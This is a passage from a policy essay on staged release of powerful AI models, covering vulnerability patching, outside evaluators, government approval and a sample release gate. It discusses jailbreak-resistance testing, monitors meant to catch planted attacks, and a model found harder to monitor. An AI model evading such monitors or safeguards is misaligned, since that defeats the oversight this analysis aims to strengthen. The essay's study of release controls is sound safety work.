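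The preparation seems to have gone better where the people who found the flaws also owned the code. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a less capable model, mostly because they were fixing their own software. Supplying a patch with each report may also help. In a separate effort on 41 open-source projects, OpenAI found 858 issues and wrote 263 patches, of which maintainers accepted 143, or about one for every six issues. OpenAI worked with far fewer projects and reviewed them more closely, so the comparison is rough.

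In open-source software, then, flaws were found much faster than they were fixed. Having more people to check reports and write patches would probably have helped more than a longer partner stage. Anthropic has begun to pay for some of this work, but its stated condition for the public release concerned only its own safeguards. If one purpose of early access is to prepare other people's systems, the decision to release should also depend on how well prepared those systems are.

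### Proposed stages and the evidence for moving between them

Thinking Machines' proposal for releasing open weights includes this kind of readiness. A developer would first give a limited group API access, then offer everyone monitored access, and might eventually publish the weights. Hosted fine-tuning could come in between.

Defenders use early access to find and repair weaknesses, and some of them fine-tune the model to build better defences. Vetted safety researchers study how it works internally. Monitored public access then shows what kinds of misuse people attempt, before the developer gives up its controls. The company sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in one of these stages.

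Thinking Machines would widen access only when the evidence supports it, and says that the sequence need not end in publication. The proposal sets the order of the stages, but Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet said what evidence should justify each move, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes should halt progress, or how to measure whether the surroundings are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework.

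Developers may also have good reason to skip the stages. A developer has little left to learn from a narrow first release if its tests reliably find dangerous abilities, it leaves a margin for what the tests miss, its safeguards withstand attack, and it monitors use closely. Staging also adds little when a new model is barely more capable than those already available.

This argument is sound if all of those conditions hold, but the 2026 releases suggest that they often don't. Anthropic was unsure whether its safeguards would withstand a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. Staging is most useful as protection against such weaknesses. It can also give defenders time even if the tests are perfect, and if a developer might release a model's weights, staging delays the one step it can't undo. A developer that considers full staging excessive could still give everyone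 the basic model and limit fine-tuning and powerful agent tools to users it can monitor closely.

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the website software Drupal, would let governments block publication of a model only if they have clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with existing tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Otherwise, the essay proposes rules for whoever controls each later decision, such as the company that connects the model to a database. It warns that a stricter system could protect the largest AI companies from competition.

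Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably pass this test. By Moonshot's figures, a model slightly better at hacking was already public, so blocking K3.1 Pro would have prevented little.

The threshold method shows when such a high bar makes sense. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 100 and a loss of 1,000, blocking an untested release is better once the chance of harm exceeds about 9%. That assumes blocking prevents the whole loss. If f is the share of the loss that it prevents, blocking is better when

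pfL > (1 − p)B.

If attackers can do nine-tenths of the damage with other models, f is 0.1, and the chance of harm must exceed 50% before blocking is worthwhile. Demanding strong evidence is therefore reasonable when similar models are easy to get. The same demand is risky for a model far ahead of its rivals, because clear evidence of catastrophic harm may arrive only after publication. *Responsibility follows control* itself accepts that the release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

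The essay and Thinking Machines differ less than they seem. The essay describes when a government should overrule a developer, while Thinking Machines describes how a developer should make its own decision. A developer can reasonably hold back a model that no government would be justified in blocking.

### Who reads the result

A pathologist, rather than the surgeon who would operate, usually examines the biopsy, and normally earns the same fee whether the result is cancer or a harmless mole. One exception is the kind of skin cancer surgery that includes checking the whole cut edge, where the surgeon commonly reads the slides. But by then a biopsy has normally established that the patient has cancer, and the surgeon only has to decide how much more skin to remove.

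In all four releases, the developer made the final judgement about its own model. This doesn't always lead to lenient decisions, since OpenAI gave Astra its most serious rating for hacking ability and then delayed it. But a company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to interpret uncertain evidence favourably. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so the company wants to sell the same abilities that most need impartial assessment.

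Outside reviewers gained better access late in 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which examines an agreed part of OpenAI's work. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

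Both arrangements came after the company's releases in the table, so they provide no evidence yet on whether an outside reader would have judged those releases differently. The power to delay a report matters because a warning published after a release can't prevent it. A developer could solve this by promising not to widen access until the evaluators have published.

Evaluators who only publish their findings can still leave the company to decide whether to widen access. That alone isn't a defect, because the patient, not the pathologist, decides whether to have surgery, on the surgeon's advice. The patient also lives with the result.

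### Consent and government approval

Many of the people who could suffer from an AI release are not the developer's customers. A hospital that an attacker breaks into using a model may never have heard of the model. Glasswing's partners chose to take part, but many open-source maintainers received a stream of reports because a company had scanned their code. They benefit from learning about real flaws, but they also have to spend time checking the other reports. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

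A developer can't ask everyone a release might affect, so a government is the most obvious body to decide on their behalf. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to ABC News, set up a framework for the government to examine the security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and officials had not finished the framework when OpenAI previewed Sol later that month. Even so, the government asked OpenAI to start with a small group, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials approved each partner individually.

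OpenAI agreed but objected to making this kind of approval the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step while it helped develop a repeatable process. The objection is strongest against letting officials choose individual customers, since that lets a government favour its friends and does little to test the model. It is much weaker against a government check of the safeguards, which would help protect the people who have no say.

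A government isn't as impartial as a pathologist, though. The US government was among Astra's first testers, and ABC News reports that the administration's relations with Anthropic were strained when it ordered the Fable 5 suspension. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for that order. An official who interprets a test result should therefore publish their reasoning, just as a company should.

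The EU leaves more of the decision to developers. Its code of practice suggests staged access, in which a company might first admit only vetted users to an API and widen access as monitoring results come in. But each company defines its own acceptable level of risk, so two companies could follow the code with very different criteria for widening access.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to internal use, which the public stages in the table don't cover. If a harm takes 60 days to appear on average, as in the earlier example, about 63% of cases would appear within 60 days and 78% within 90, compared with roughly 20% during Sol's 13-day preview.

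Amodei's outline also includes outside testing and gives the government power to block risky training, so testers could examine the model during the wait and the government could act on their findings.

### A sample gate

Suppose that a developer has given a hosted model with strong hacking abilities to 200 organisations and wants to offer it to the public. Before the trial begins, it could publish a gate like this one:

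| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Evidence required | Three outside teams each attack the final safeguards for four weeks and find no universal jailbreak. The monitors catch all of 29 planted attacks. Maintainers have fixed at least half of the serious flaws that they learned of in the first month. |
| Reader | An outside evaluator sees the raw results and publishes a verdict before the release. Its fee doesn't depend on the verdict. |
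| Stopping condition | If anybody finds a universal jailbreak or uses the model in a serious attack, the developer admits no new users until it has fixed the problem and repeated the tests. |
| Deadline | The evaluator reports by day 90. If evidence is missing, access stays as it is for up to 30 more days. After that, the developer ends the trial or starts a new one. |

The numbers are illustrative, but each has a reason. There are 29 attacks because monitors that miss one in ten would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. Ninety days is the usual period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, and it fits within the 6 to 12 months in which Anthropic expected rivals to catch up. The outside teams should first show that they can break a deliberately weakened version of the safeguards, because an unskilled team's failure to break the full version would be weak evidence that it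 works.

Any fixed target can distort behaviour. A developer could reach the patching target by reporting only flaws that are easy to fix, so the evaluator should also see the flaws that the developer found but didn't report. The developer can improve its chances honestly by sending patches with its reports or paying maintainers for their time.

The deadline prevents the developer from extending the trial until the results happen to look good, and the evaluator from holding up a useful model indefinitely. Access stays narrow if the evidence is late, because otherwise a developer could pass by withholding data until time ran out. If a rival publishes an equally capable model during the trial, the evaluator should publicly revise the gate to take that into account.

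A developer that wants to publish weights would need a stricter version. The developer could not count on monitors, so the outside teams would have to test the model with adversarial fine-tuning. The stopping condition would also have to apply before publication. The developer should not promise a publication date until the evaluator has reported.

Fable 5 would not have passed this gate on 9 June. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test and would have had the rest of its four weeks to finish it. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them by 22 May, although many of those reports were recent. The release would probably have come some weeks later, and defenders without access to Mythos Preview would also have had to wait.
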